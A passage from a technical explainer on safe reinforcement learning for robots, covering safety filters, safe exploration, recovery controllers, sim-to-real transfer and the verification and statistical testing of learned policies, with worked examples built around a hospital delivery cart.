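At each step of training, the policy proposes a velocity $u_\pi$ and the filter computes the nearest safe velocity $u_{\text{safe}}$, using the formula for a single linear test. The simulated robot carries out the safe velocity. Training also adds a penalty to the reward:

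$$r_{\text{cbf}}=\min\big(a^{\top}u_\pi-b,\;0\big)+\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\lVert u_\pi-u_{\text{safe}}\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\Big)-1 .$$

The penalty's first term measures how badly the proposal failed the test, and the rest measures how much the filter changed it. A proposal that passes incurs no penalty. The filter prevents collisions during training, and the penalty trains the policy to make proposals that pass without correction.

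Yang and colleagues tested each component on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal among obstacles. The table gives the share of 1,000 random layouts in which it succeeded.

| Used in training | Filter on at test | Filter off at test |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | – | 91.9% |
| Neither | – | 51.4% |

The policy trained with only the filter came to depend on it, and without the filter it did worse than a policy that had never had one. Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig had warned of this dependence in *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024), and noted that it does not matter as long as the filter stays on.

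Most of the benefit that remains without the filter seems to come from the penalty. The gap between 92.7% and 91.9% is about what chance could produce with 1,000 layouts. Training with the filter made a clearer difference when the simulator added random errors to the robot's motion. With no filter at test time, the policy trained with both the filter and the penalty then succeeded in 91.7% of layouts, compared with 87.6% for the policy trained with the penalty alone.

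Yang and colleagues then trained a Unitree G1 humanoid in simulation and ran the policies on the real robot with no filter. For obstacles, the barrier was the distance between a circle around the robot and one around the nearest obstacle. For stairs, it was the distance between the swinging foot and the next riser. They did not write barriers for the whole body.

The humanoid steered around obstacles even when its operator commanded it to walk into them. It also climbed outdoor concrete stairs and a set of indoor steps 0.3 metres high, where it caught its feet and stumbled when running a policy trained without the barrier. The stair training also changed the reward for lifting the feet and penalised forces on the swinging foot, so the barrier may not account for the whole improvement. The tests show that the method can transfer to hardware, but Yang and colleagues report no success rates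 for the real robot, so how often it fails there is unknown.

### Can the policy do without the filter?

Yang and colleagues give two practical reasons for removing the filter from a humanoid. The robot has little computing power to spare, and its noisy sensors can give the filter a wrong estimate of the robot's state. The first reason is weak for their own filter because it needs only a few multiplications. The second is more serious because a filter that misjudges the distance to a wall may override a good action, and a sudden correction in mid-stride could make a humanoid fall. A policy trained with noisy observations can learn to allow for the noise.

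The main argument for keeping the filter is that it need not make the robot worse at its task. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a policy trained behind a filter can eventually perform as well as the best policy that respects the constraint. The proof requires a filter that blocks every violation and nothing else. Real filters usually block some harmless actions too, so the robot loses any reward those actions would have brought. *FAITH* (2026) also trains its policy behind a filter and deploys the two together. It leaves safety out of the task reward, so the policy never has to trade safety against task performance. *Turning Safety into Competence* argues that using the same filter in training and deployment is critical, because the policy learns tactics that rarely trigger that filter.

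The results in *CBF-RL* also support keeping the filter. Switching it off raised the best policy's failure rate from 1.0% to 7.3%. That policy had learned the constraint well enough to avoid most collisions, but not well enough to replace the filter. A policy that seldom needs correcting also loses little performance when the filter is kept.

Removing the filter also changes what can be guaranteed about safety. A filter guarantees that the robot stays in its safe set if the model is accurate, the barrier is valid and the state is measured reliably, whereas a penalty during training only encourages the robot to stay there. Where the state is easy to measure, as for a cart with a good distance sensor, the best choice is to train with both the filter and the penalty and leave the filter on after training. For a humanoid that has to estimate its surroundings from a noisy camera, removing the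 filter may be reasonable, but the case for its safety then depends on how the policy performs in many trials.

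## Exploring safely while learning

A safety filter relies on a model of the robot, but a robot that is still learning may not have a good one. To get one, it has to try actions with unknown results. *Safe exploration* means trying new behaviour to learn from it without violating constraints. This is stricter than the usual goal of constrained training, where the policy only has to meet its limit by the end of training.

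In *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning: Theory and Applications in Robotics*, Berkenkamp (2019) distinguishes safe exploration from the problem of a badly chosen objective. In safe exploration, engineers can specify what counts as unsafe, but they do not know which actions will lead to unsafe outcomes.

### Why a robot needs some prior knowledge

A robot that knows nothing in advance cannot be sure of avoiding every violation. The argument has four premises:

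- The constraint applies from the robot's very first action.
- Any action might be unsafe, including doing nothing. (A drone that does nothing in mid-air falls.)
- The robot can find out whether an action is safe only by taking it.
- The result of one action reveals nothing about any other.

No rule for choosing the robot's first action is safe in every environment consistent with what the robot knows. If the first action turns out to be harmless, the robot learns only that it can repeat that action, and every new action is as risky as the first. If each untried action independently has a 1% chance of being unsafe, a robot that tries 100 of them has a 63% chance of at least one violation. The robot can avoid this risk by repeating actions that have worked, but then it stops learning.

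The argument rules out a guarantee, though a robot may still be lucky. To get a guarantee, engineers have to supply knowledge that makes some of the premises false:

| Prior knowledge | How it helps | Example for the hospital cart |
|---|---|---|
| A safe starting policy | The robot has something safe to do | Creeping along at 0.2 m/s |
| Smoothness of the cost | One measurement limits the cost of similar actions | Driving slightly faster pushes only slightly harder |
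| A dynamics model with error bounds | The robot can predict results before it acts | The brakes slow the cart by 0.8 to 1.2 m/s² |
| A recovery controller | The robot can correct a mistake before it does harm | Automatic braking and reversing |
| A simulator | Mistakes happen to a virtual robot | A virtual ward |

Knowing one safe action is often not enough for a robot to explore safely. A cart that can safely move at 0.2 m/s can start moving, but it can never speed up unless it has some reason to think that 0.25 m/s is safe too. Wachi and colleagues point out that a robot cannot infer whether a decision is safe if the cost has no regularity.

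### The ability to return

An action can be harmless in itself and still leave the robot stuck. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, compare this to skiing into a valley that has no lift back up. Most exploration algorithms don't account for this danger because they are based on the assumption that the robot can get from any state to any other, which is false for a helicopter that can crash.

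Moldovan and Abbeel therefore define safety as the ability to return. A robot leaves its home state $s_0$ and follows an exploration policy $\pi_o$ until a random time $T$, when an operator recalls it. It then switches to a return policy $\pi_r$. The exploration policy is *δ-safe* if some return policy satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{P\sim\beta}\Big[\mathbb{P}\big(\text{the robot gets back to } s_0 \mid \pi_o \text{ until } T,\ \text{then } \pi_r,\ \text{dynamics } P\big)\Big]\ge\delta .$$

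Here $\beta$ is the robot's belief, which assigns a probability to each possible version of the dynamics. For a helicopter learning to fly, $\delta=0.98$ means a 98% chance of landing safely after the recall.

The same return policy must work for every version of the dynamics. Suppose the cart could ride a lift down to a basement with two exits, one leading home and the other into a room it cannot leave. A way home certainly exists, but the cart does not know which exit it is and has only a 50% chance of picking it, so the trip is not 0.98-safe.

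Safety also depends on how often the robot takes a risk. A 1% chance of getting stuck might be acceptable for a rover that crosses a patch of sand once, but over 200 crossings the chance of getting stuck at least once rises to about 87%.

Returnability is a stricter requirement than staying within an invariant safe set. A rover trapped at the bottom of a crater can stay parked there forever without damage, but it can't leave to explore anywhere else.

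Moldovan and Abbeel proved that deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, which probably makes an exact answer impractical to compute for large problems. So they use a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently. It replaces the uncertain dynamics with their average and subtracts a penalty wherever the robot is unsure what an action will do. The algorithm first finds the best way home from every state, then the most informative exploration policy that meets the condition.

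Moldovan and Abbeel tested their method on a simulated rover exploring 2 square kilometres of Martian terrain for 15,000 steps. They scored each run by how much the rover reduced the entropy, or uncertainty, of its height map. An ordinary exploration algorithm scored 3,214 before the rover got stuck in a crater. With $\delta=0.98$ the score was 7,680, and with $\delta=0.70$ it was 35,975. The safety constraint helped the rover learn more, because getting stuck ends learning. However, the highest score came with $\delta=0.70$, which allows a 30% chance that the rover never gets home. When they used the average dynamics without the penalty, the rover did as badly as with no constraint.

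### Certifying new actions from measurements

Suppose the cart opens swing doors by pushing them with its bumper, and a door can take at most 100 N. Engineers want the cart to learn how fast it can drive into the door. They know that 0.2 m/s is safe, and they assume that the force rises by at most 200 N for each extra metre per second. This number is the Lipschitz constant $L$, which expresses how smooth they take the force to be. If the cart has measured a force $F(v)$ at speed $v$, a new speed $v'$ is safe whenever

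$$F(v)+L\,|v'-v|\le100 .$$

At 0.2 m/s the cart measures a force of 40 N. The force at a higher speed $v'$ is then at most $40+200\,(v'-0.2)$, which reaches 100 N at 0.5 m/s. One measurement is therefore enough to certify every speed up to 0.5 m/s, including speeds the cart has never tried. The cart next drives at 0.5 m/s and measures 70 N. The new bound, $70+200\,(v'-0.5)$, reaches 100 N at 0.65 m/s.

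If the force keeps rising by 100 N per m/s, as these measurements suggest, the true limit is 0.8 m/s. The cart halves the remaining gap with each step, moving to 0.725 and then about 0.76 m/s. Sensor error makes the steps smaller. If the sensor could be off by 5 N, the cart would have to treat its first reading as 45 N and could certify speeds only up to 0.475 m/s.

The certificate fails if the smoothness assumption is false. Suppose the force rises by 100 N per m/s up to 0.4 m/s, where the bumper's padding is fully compressed, and by 800 N per m/s after that. The cart still measures 40 N at 0.2 m/s, and the rule still certifies 0.5 m/s. The force at that speed is 140 N, so the cart exceeds the limit on its second trial, and it could not have predicted this from the first measurement. With the correct constant of 800 N per m/s, the same measurement would have certified speeds only up to 0.275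 m/s, which is safe but makes learning slow.

#### SafeOpt on a real drone

SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, automates this kind of search. As Berkenkamp describes it, the algorithm uses a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that gives a prediction and a margin of error for every untried setting. The margin grows with distance from past measurements. A setting counts as safe if even the pessimistic end of its predicted range meets the limit. SafeOpt then tries the setting with the largest margin of error among the safe ones that could be the best or could enlarge the safe set.

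SafeOpt can find the best setting only within the region it can reach through safe trials. If doors rattled dangerously between 0.8 and 0.9 m/s but not at 1 m/s, the cart, starting from a lower speed, would never test 1 m/s.

Berkenkamp extended SafeOpt to several constraints and tested it on a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, a small quadrotor. The drone had to move one metre and settle there, while the algorithm tuned two settings of its flight controller. The search range deliberately included settings certain to cause a crash. The constraint was that no trial should perform significantly worse than the initial controller, which was stable but poor. In 30 trials, the algorithm never tried a setting that broke this constraint, and it found a faster and smoother controller.

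A second experiment, with a different controller, ended in a serious crash. The performance score measured only how closely the drone followed its target position, and safety was again defined as a minimum score. Aggressive settings scored well but amplified measurement noise. The algorithm treated them as safe because they met its only constraint, so applying that constraint more cautiously would not have prevented the crash. Berkenkamp then also limited the drone's rotation to 0.5 radians per second, and the algorithm explored without violating either constraint.

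#### From settings to journeys

A drone can land and try any setting next, but a rover has to drive to each new place. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, extended SafeOpt to this case. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, adds a state to the set it may visit only if:

- measurements elsewhere certify the state as safe;
- the robot can reach it in one step from the current set;
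- the robot can get back to the current set through certified states.

Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on a simulated rover in a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars next to a crater. A slope of more than 30 degrees could damage the rover, so the algorithm used a limit of 25 degrees. It explored over 80% of the area that the rover could safely reach, without attempting an unsafe slope. When they removed the return condition, the rover soon reached a place with no safe path to its next target. When they removed the slope condition instead, it crossed the crater's edge and attempted an unsafe slope.

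SafeMDP's guarantee assumes that the rover always ends up where it is sent. Turchetta and colleagues also had to tune the smoothness settings to get both safety and good coverage. Tuning is easy in a simulator, where a bad setting does no damage, but an operator with a single rover on Mars would have to choose the right settings the first time.

### Planning for the worst plausible model

SafeOpt reduces each trial to a few numbers. With a dynamics model, a robot can predict the whole course of a trial in advance, even under a policy unlike any it has used. Early in learning the model is inaccurate, so the robot has to be pessimistic and accept a policy only if it would be safe under every model that fits the data. For $\mathcal F_n$, the set of models still plausible after $n$ episodes, the condition is

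$$\max_{f\in\mathcal F_n} J_c(\pi,f)\le\xi ,$$

where $J_c(\pi,f)$ is the expected cost of policy $\pi$ if $f$ is the true model, and $\xi$ is the limit.

Worst-case assumptions restrict a robot less as it collects data. If the cart's braking deceleration could be anywhere from 0.8 to 1.2 m/s², the cart has to allow 2.5 metres to stop from top speed, as on the wet floor. A few gentle stops might narrow the range to between 0.95 and 1.05 m/s², and the cart would then need to allow only 2.1 metres.

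For most robots, finding the worst model in the set takes too much computation. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead draws $M$ random models and requires the policy to meet a slightly stricter limit under each one. The stricter limit accounts for the difference between the real robot and the closest sampled model.

A further condition makes the robot explore by requiring a policy that leads it through enough situations in which the model is uncertain. If the policy with the highest predicted reward already does this, the condition has no effect. If no safe policy can do it, the robot has nothing important left to learn safely, and exploration ends.

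Vignola and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode, including the first. The proof assumes a known bound $B$ on the error of the initial model, and at least one policy that is safe under every model within that bound. It also needs enough sampled models, roughly

$$M\approx\ln(1/\delta)\;e^{\,n_x(B^2/2+\varphi)} ,$$

where $\delta$ is the permitted chance that no sample is close enough to the truth, $n_x$ is the number of state variables, and $\varphi$ is a positive number that grows as the required closeness becomes stricter. With seven state variables, $B=2$ and $\delta=5\%$, this comes to at least 3.6 million models. The experiments used 30 or fewer.

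In two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart, the method still stayed within its cost limit in every episode of five training runs. A version that checked the constraint only on the average model broke the limit in both tasks.

Vignola and colleagues also trained a physical remote-controlled race car to reach a target behind a pile of tyres, sending it 60 commands a second. They first recorded 25,000 steps of driving, about seven minutes, under a safe but mediocre policy, and used the recordings to train five neural networks to predict the car's motion. The car then practised for 75 episodes in each of three runs. The cost was the kinetic energy it lost in collisions, and the limit was 15. Average cost stayed within the limit throughout, and the car's reward rose above that of the initial policy. A version that used only the average prediction had higher costs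 during training.

This is good evidence that pessimism helps on a real machine, but the limit allows light contact with the tyres, so a run with no violations may still include collisions. The proof does not cover the neural-network version.

### Recovery controllers

Another approach is to let the learner make mistakes and intervene before they do harm. A *recovery controller* takes over when the robot leaves a region that its designers consider safe, and steers it back. For a walking robot, the designers can define this region by the body's height and tilt, and the controller returns the robot to a standing position. A recovery controller may run for many time steps, whereas filters usually correct one action at a time.

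The simplest kind of safeguard is an emergency stop. Wachi and colleagues build one into their algorithm, MASE. At each step, MASE lists the actions whose predicted cost, plus a margin of error, is within the limit. If the list is empty, it stops the robot, resets it to its starting state and penalises the action that led there. The penalty is smaller when the margin of error is large, because the stop may have been due to an uncertain estimate rather than real danger. MASE recalculates old penalties as its estimates improve. In simulated tests it violated no constraints, even during training, but on a real robot somebody may have to perform each reset.

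#### How interventions bias learning

Policy-gradient methods such as PPO assume that the policy chose every action in the training data. In their simplest form, they change the weights $\theta$ in the direction

$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\;R\Big],$$

where $R$ is the total reward of the episode. Actions from episodes with high reward become more likely.

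Suppose the cart is outside its safe region, in a state where the policy would brake with probability $p$ but the recovery controller always brakes. Changing $p$ has no effect on what happens in this state, so the correct update to $p$ is zero. The formula gives $R/p$ instead. With $p=0.1$ and $R=5$, the update is 50, a strong push towards braking. If later events in the episode had made $R=-5$, the update would have been −50, an equally strong push away from braking. Neither update is based on a comparison between braking and the cart's other possible actions.

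The standard remedy, importance sampling, reweights each action by how likely the policy was to choose it compared with the controller. This does not work for a deterministic controller, which has no probability density to divide by.

Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026), in *SafeExplorer*, leave the controller's steps out of the sum:

$$\nabla J_{\text{mix}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\mathbb{1}(s_t\in\mathcal C)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\;R\Big].$$

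Here $\mathcal C$ is the safe region and $J_{\text{mix}}$ is the expected reward of the policy and controller working together. This estimate is provably unbiased. The controller does not depend on $\theta$, so its choices contribute nothing to the gradient. Rewards received after the controller takes over still count in $R$, so training discourages the actions that took the robot out of the safe region.

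*SafeExplorer* also calculates the value of states outside the safe region directly from how each recovery ended, and trains the policy to imitate the controller's actions only from successful recoveries. The safe region grows during training, so the policy gradually has to manage more by itself.

#### Counting the falls

Daneshmand and colleagues tested the method on three simulated robots: HalfCheetah, the four-legged Ant, and a model of the Unitree Go1, which is a commercial four-legged robot. The table gives the number of falls per training run, averaged over ten runs. Recovery RL and Safe Legged are adapted versions of earlier methods. Both versions use the same recovery controller but do not correct the bias.

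| Method | HalfCheetah | Ant | Go1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,899 | 37,600 | 17,458 |
| Recovery RL | 1,298 | 51,987 | 1,753 |
| Safe Legged | 1,135 | 55,202 | 5,410 |
| CPO | 17 | 838 | 37,364 |
| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 9 | 3,586 | 12,859 |
| *SafeExplorer* | 15 | 866 | 830 |

*SafeExplorer* fell far less often than PPO on every robot and earned at least as much reward. CPO fell about as often as *SafeExplorer* on HalfCheetah and Ant but earned much less reward, and on Go1 it fell more than twice as often as PPO.

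These counts exclude falls during the training of the recovery controllers. Including them shrinks the reduction relative to PPO from 255-fold to 21-fold on HalfCheetah, from 43-fold to 2-fold on Ant, and from 21-fold to 2.8-fold on Go1. Most of the falls therefore happened before the runs in the table began. Engineers can lower the number of falls per task by using one recovery controller for several tasks.

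Correcting the bias is also not enough. On HalfCheetah, the version with only this correction earned the lowest reward of any variant tested. Selective imitation mattered most on Ant, where the recovery controller was unreliable and 8.7% of its interventions ended in a fall. There, the full method reached the target reward in all ten runs, while no version without selective imitation reached it in more than two. On Walker2D, another simulated robot, weak controllers were worse than none, leading to about three times as many falls as PPO alone.

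Even 830 falls would be far too many for most real robots. Daneshmand and colleagues say they aim to reduce falls, and do not claim that the method is ready to train a robot from scratch on hardware.

### Making the mistakes in simulation

All of those falls were simulated, which raises the question of why a real robot should explore at all. According to Magliano and colleagues, most work on dynamic robot skills relies on *domain randomisation*. Developers train the policy in many simulators that differ in properties such as friction, mass and delays, then transfer the finished policy to the real robot.

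The case for training in simulation is strong. Simulated falls do no harm, so the learner can have as many as it needs. It can practise emergencies that a cautious robot would never enter, such as a child running out in front of the cart. A policy that can handle every simulated floor from icy to sticky should also handle the real one. Nobody has to guess a smoothness constant, and the robot finishes learning before it meets a patient.

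Simulation also makes it practical to collect enough training data. Training on Go1 took 16 million steps, which at 50 commands a second would take one real robot 89 hours, not counting the time to pick it up after each fall. The humanoids that Mestres and colleagues and Yang and colleagues trained in simulation both worked on real hardware with no further training.

But a randomised simulator is also a form of prior knowledge, and it can be wrong in the same way as a smoothness constant. Suppose developers vary the cart's braking between 0.8 and 1.2 m/s², and the policy learns to start braking 2.5 metres from a person. If a polished floor allows only 0.6 m/s², the cart is still moving at 1 m/s when it reaches the person. The developers could extend the range down to 0.5 m/s², but a policy that prepares for the worst then has to start braking 4 metres away on every floor. A policy with a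 memory can do better by estimating from the cart's recent motion how slippery the floor is, but it has practised only on the kinds of floor its developers thought of.

Little is known about how often transferred policies break their limits on real robots, and neither of those humanoid studies reported it. Magliano and colleagues argue that robustness to random variation may not be enough where safety is critical, but they do not measure how far it falls short.

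The physical experiments show what is hard to simulate. The drone's built-in controller was proprietary, and Berkenkamp had no model of it or of the system's time delays. The race car had delays in its motors and motion-capture system, so its networks needed recent measurements and commands to predict the car's motion.

Both machines kept improving through practice in the real world. In a later experiment, the drone used what it had learned from flying in a circle at 1 m/s to increase its speed safely to 1.8 m/s. These results show that learning can continue on hardware within stated limits, but neither machine started from a policy trained in simulation, so they do not show that such a policy would have failed. Daneshmand and colleagues report that fine-tuning in the real world has become common for legged robots. Any robot being fine-tuned this way is exploring again, however it was first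 trained.

The evidence favours making most of the mistakes in simulation and treating the first real trials as safe exploration. These two steps fit together well in the framework of Vignola and colleagues, where the initial model can come from a simulator and the error bound $B$ covers the difference between that model and reality. Engineers cannot get this bound from the simulator itself, so they have to compare its predictions with the real machine. For the cart, they could start with slow runs and gentle stops in an empty corridor, and raise the speed limit only as the measurements allow.

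## Verifying a learned policy

After training, someone must decide whether the policy is safe enough to use. *Verification* means establishing, by proof or by statistics, that a policy meets a stated constraint. The resulting claim consists of a model of the world, a specification, and a method for checking one against the other, none of which covers everything.

The model for the hospital cart might be its equations of motion with brakes that deliver 1 m/s². A proof based on that model does not cover the wet floor, where the cart can still hit somebody. The specification might be $d\ge0$, which omits every other requirement, so a cart that never touches anyone can still park in front of a fire door. The method might be proof or testing. A proof covers every state in a stated region, but the computation may run out of time before it reaches an answer. Testing always produces a result, but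 only for conditions like those tested.

### Bounding a network's outputs

A proof has to cover infinitely many inputs, so it works with ranges instead of single numbers. Take the cart with direct speed control, and let $h$ be its margin, the gap to the person minus 0.5 metres. Suppose training produced this very small network:

$$r_1=\max(0,h),\qquad r_2=\max(0,h-2),\qquad v=0.8\,r_1-0.8\,r_2 .$$

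Each $r$ is a *ReLU* unit, a common building block of neural networks that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The commanded speed rises with the margin, reaching 1.6 m/s at a margin of 2 metres, and stays constant for larger margins.

An engineer wants to prove that the speed never exceeds 2 m/s for margins between 1 and 3 metres. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, computes bounds one layer at a time. Here $r_1$ lies between 1 and 3 and $r_2$ between 0 and 1, so $v$ lies between $0.8-0.8=0$ and $2.4-0=2.4$. The upper bound is above 2, so the proof fails, although the policy does obey the limit. The bound is too high because it combines $r_1=3$ with $r_2=0$, and no margin produces both.

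Two refinements fix this. One splits the region at 2 metres, where the second unit switches on. Below that point, $r_2$ is zero and the speed lies between 0.8 and 1.6 m/s. The other carries formulas through the network instead of numbers. Above 2 metres, both units are on, so $v=0.8h-0.8(h-2)=1.6$ exactly. The highest speed in the whole region is therefore 1.6 m/s, which proves the claim. Modern verifiers combine the two refinements by carrying linear bounds through the layers and splitting the region only where the bounds are too loose.

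Splitting makes large networks hard to verify. A network with 300 ReLU units has up to $2^{300}$ (about $10^{90}$) on/off patterns. A verifier can skip nearly all of them if most units never switch within the region, but this isn't guaranteed.

### Propagating the bounds through the dynamics

A bound on the next command does not show where the robot ends up, so the verifier also has to push the ranges through the dynamics. With a command every 0.1 seconds, the cart's margin changes by

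$$h_{k+1}=h_k-0.1\,v_k .$$

Suppose the cart starts with a margin between 1 and 2 metres. Its speed is then between 0.8 and 1.6 m/s. Subtracting the fastest motion from the smallest margin, and the slowest motion from the largest, gives a new range of 0.84 to 1.92 metres, which is wider than the starting range. But since $v=0.8h$, every margin shrinks by 8%, so the true range is 0.92 to 1.84 metres.

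The error compounds, and after seven steps the calculated range extends to −0.02 metres. The verifier therefore reports that the cart may have crossed the line, although the true margin is still at least 0.56 metres. Better tools avoid this false alarm by tracking how the speed depends on the margin, which in this example gives the exact answer. With a real network and nonlinear dynamics, the calculated range is always somewhat too wide, and the excess grows with every step. The result also covers only the calculated steps.

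### Checking a learned certificate

A control barrier function avoids the step-by-step calculation, because a single check over the whole safe set covers all future time. For this cart, the check requires that the speed in metres per second not exceed the margin $h$ in metres. The network passes everywhere, since $0.8h\le h$ when the margin is below 2 metres and $1.6\le h$ when it is above, so the cart never crosses the line.

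A *Lyapunov function* provides the corresponding proof that a robot reaches its target. It is positive everywhere except at the target, and it decreases at every step under the policy. If the target is the stopping line, $h$ itself can serve as the Lyapunov function, because the margin shrinks at every step.

Nobody can write down such functions by hand for most robots, so engineers train a second network to act as one. A common procedure alternates between training and checking:

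1. Train a candidate barrier on a sample of states.
2. Have a verifier search the whole region for a state that breaks one of the conditions. The candidate must be negative in every failure state, non-negative in every starting state, and must not fall faster than the test permits.
3. If the verifier finds such a state, add it to the training data and return to the first step.
4. If the verifier proves that no such state exists, the candidate is a valid certificate.

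Suppose the candidate for the accelerating cart is $h=d-0.5v$, learned from data on driving at up to 0.5 m/s. It is valid at those speeds. The verifier searches speeds up to 2 m/s and returns the state $v=2$, $d=1$. The candidate is zero there, so the state counts as just safe, but the cart needs 2 metres to stop and has only 1. Even under full braking, the candidate's value falls by 1.5 per second. Retraining might produce $h=d-2v$, which never falls under full braking at any speed up to 2 m/s, so a policy that brakes fully at the edge of the set passes.

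The repaired certificate is valid but cautious, since it requires 4 metres at top speed when 2 would be enough. A more flexible network could approximate the true $v^2/2$ more closely but would be harder to check. The loop may also never end, either because the policy is unsafe or because the verifier runs out of time.

A learned function serves as a proof only once it has been checked exhaustively. Random sampling alone can easily miss errors like those in Feng and colleagues' learned safe set if those errors cluster in a corner of the state space.

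### The scale of existing proofs

A landmark 2017 study proved properties of the ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft on how to avoid one another. Each network has 5 inputs and 300 ReLU units, and proving a single property took from minutes to about two days. Verifiers have since handled networks with millions of weights, but most of these were image classifiers, and the verifiers mostly checked only that small changes to one given image do not alter its label.

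Proofs that include the robot's motion have been limited to much smaller networks. One standard benchmark for verification tools is a simulated quadrotor with 12 state variables, controlled by a network with three layers of 64 units and roughly 9,000 weights. The task is to bound the quadrotor's motion over five seconds of flight, and good tools finish within minutes.

A vision-language-action model is far outside this range. OpenVLA, one of the systems that Li and colleagues describe, has 7 billion parameters, about 750,000 times as many as the quadrotor's controller. Defining the inputs that a proof must cover may be a bigger problem than size. For the cart, they are a range of gaps and speeds. For a camera, they would have to be something like "every image that shows a person in a corridor", which nobody knows how to write as a set of pixel values. Li and colleagues list certified robustness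 of whole robot trajectories as an open problem. For robots of this kind, the evidence has to come mainly from statistics.

### Counting clean runs

The simplest statistical evidence is a series of trials without a failure. Let $p$ be the unknown probability of failure in one run. The chance of $n$ clean runs in a row is $(1-p)^n$ if the runs are independent. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which this chance has dropped to 5%:

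$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

Ten deliveries without a failure show, with 95% confidence, only that the cart's failure rate is below 26%. Showing that it fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 deliveries takes about 30,000 deliveries without a failure, which is 104 days of continuous driving at five minutes each. If one delivery fails, the upper bound on the failure rate after $n$ deliveries rises to about $4.7/n$, and the cart needs about 47,000 deliveries in total.

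The runs also have to be independent, and in practice they rarely are. Suppose the cart makes 300 deliveries in each of 100 corridors without a failure. If failures depend on the driver and the moment, the deliveries count as 30,000 independent trials. If failures depend on the corridor, because of a glass door or a dark floor, the deliveries count as closer to 100 trials, and up to 3% of corridors could still be dangerous.

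Testing repeatedly until a policy passes also weakens the evidence. A policy whose failure rate is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing the test. If developers test 20 such policies and release whichever passes, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Developers therefore have to count failed attempts when they assess a pass.

Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* that testing safety in the real world is itself unsafe, as well as slow and costly. They conclude that the safety case for a general-purpose robot must rest largely on offline evaluation, such as simulation, together with a limited number of rigorous hardware trials. They also want developers to grade failures by severity, because a single total that includes both spilled soup and broken fingers is hard to use.

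### Searching for failures

Most runs in random testing are uneventful deliveries, so engineers can search deliberately for failures instead. They list what can vary in a simulation, such as when a person steps out, how fast they walk and how slippery the floor is. An optimiser then adjusts these values to minimise the closest distance between the cart and the person, until it finds a collision or meets another stopping condition.

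For robots that follow instructions and use cameras, Sinha and colleagues describe searches that reword the instruction or alter the scene's appearance until the policy fails. This practice, known as red-teaming, is standard for other AI systems but still new in robotics. World models could let developers test policies in dangerous situations without staging them. But these models predict poorly in situations missing from their training data, which often include the rare accidents that matter most.

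A failure found this way is useful because developers can reproduce and fix it. But the search doesn't measure the failure rate, because an optimiser that finds 40 collisions in 1,000 attempts was trying to cause them. To estimate the rate, the engineer has to know how often each situation occurs. If somebody runs out in front of the cart once in 10,000 deliveries and the cart hits them in 2% of those cases, the result is 2 such collisions per million deliveries. Estimating the 2% takes only thousands of simulated emergencies, whereas waiting for them to occur by chance would take tens of millions of deliveries. If the 1 in 10,000 figure is wrong, the estimated collision rate will be wrong by the same factor.

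A search that finds no failures is weak evidence of safety. The optimiser may have been poor, or a failure may depend on something that nobody thought to vary.

### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* uses past errors to set a margin for the next case, without assuming any particular shape for the error distribution. Suppose the cart predicts where a person will be half a second from now, and engineers have recorded the prediction error in 99 encounters. They sort the errors and take the 95th smallest, say 0.4 metres. In the next encounter, the error will be at most 0.4 metres with at least 95% probability.

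The argument is about ranks. If the 99 old encounters and the new one are *exchangeable*, meaning that any order of the hundred is as likely as any other, the new error is equally likely to be the smallest, the largest or anything between. It has at most a 5% chance of being among the largest five. The cart can therefore add 0.4 metres to its stopping distance and know how often that will fall short. In general, with $n$ recorded errors and a permitted miss rate $\delta$, the margin is the error with rank

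$$\big\lceil (n+1)(1-\delta)\big\rceil .$$

The method suits large networks because it needs only their outputs. It still requires at least 9,999 recorded encounters for a miss rate of 1 in 10,000, because with fewer the formula gives a rank beyond the end of the list. That is fewer than the 30,000 clean runs above because the guarantee is weaker. It averages over which encounters the engineers happened to record, whereas the bound from clean runs holds with 95% confidence. The guarantee also averages over people, so the margin may be larger than necessary for those who walk steadily and too small for patients on crutches.

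### Many simulated runs and a few real ones

Simulation offers plenty of runs, but the simulator may be wrong. One remedy is to use real trials to measure the simulator's error. The engineer repeats each real trial in simulation under matching conditions, and estimates

$$\hat p=\underbrace{\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}S_i}_{\text{many simulated runs}}+\;\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(R_j-S'_j\big)}_{\text{correction from matched pairs}} ,$$

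where $R_j$ is 1 if real trial $j$ ended in contact and 0 otherwise, and $S'_j$ is the same for its simulated twin. Suppose 4% of 10,000 simulated attempts end in contact. In 100 matched pairs, the real robot makes contact 7 times and the simulated one 5 times. The corrected estimate is $4\%+2\%=6\%$.

How much this helps depends on how often the two agree within each pair. If they disagree in only 4 of the 100 pairs, the combined estimate is about as precise as one from 160 real trials alone. For a contact rate of several per cent, this is a useful reduction in the number of real trials needed.

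Comparing paired real and simulated runs is much less useful for rare accidents. Suppose the real and simulated robots agreed in all 100 pairs. By the same arithmetic as for clean runs, they could still disagree in up to 3% of cases. A million simulated deliveries without an accident cannot show that the real accident rate is below 1 in 10,000, because the simulator's error could be up to 300 times that rate. Sinha and colleagues describe rigorously combining large, imperfect tests with limited real ones as part of the central challenge in evaluating these robots.

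### When the future differs from the tests

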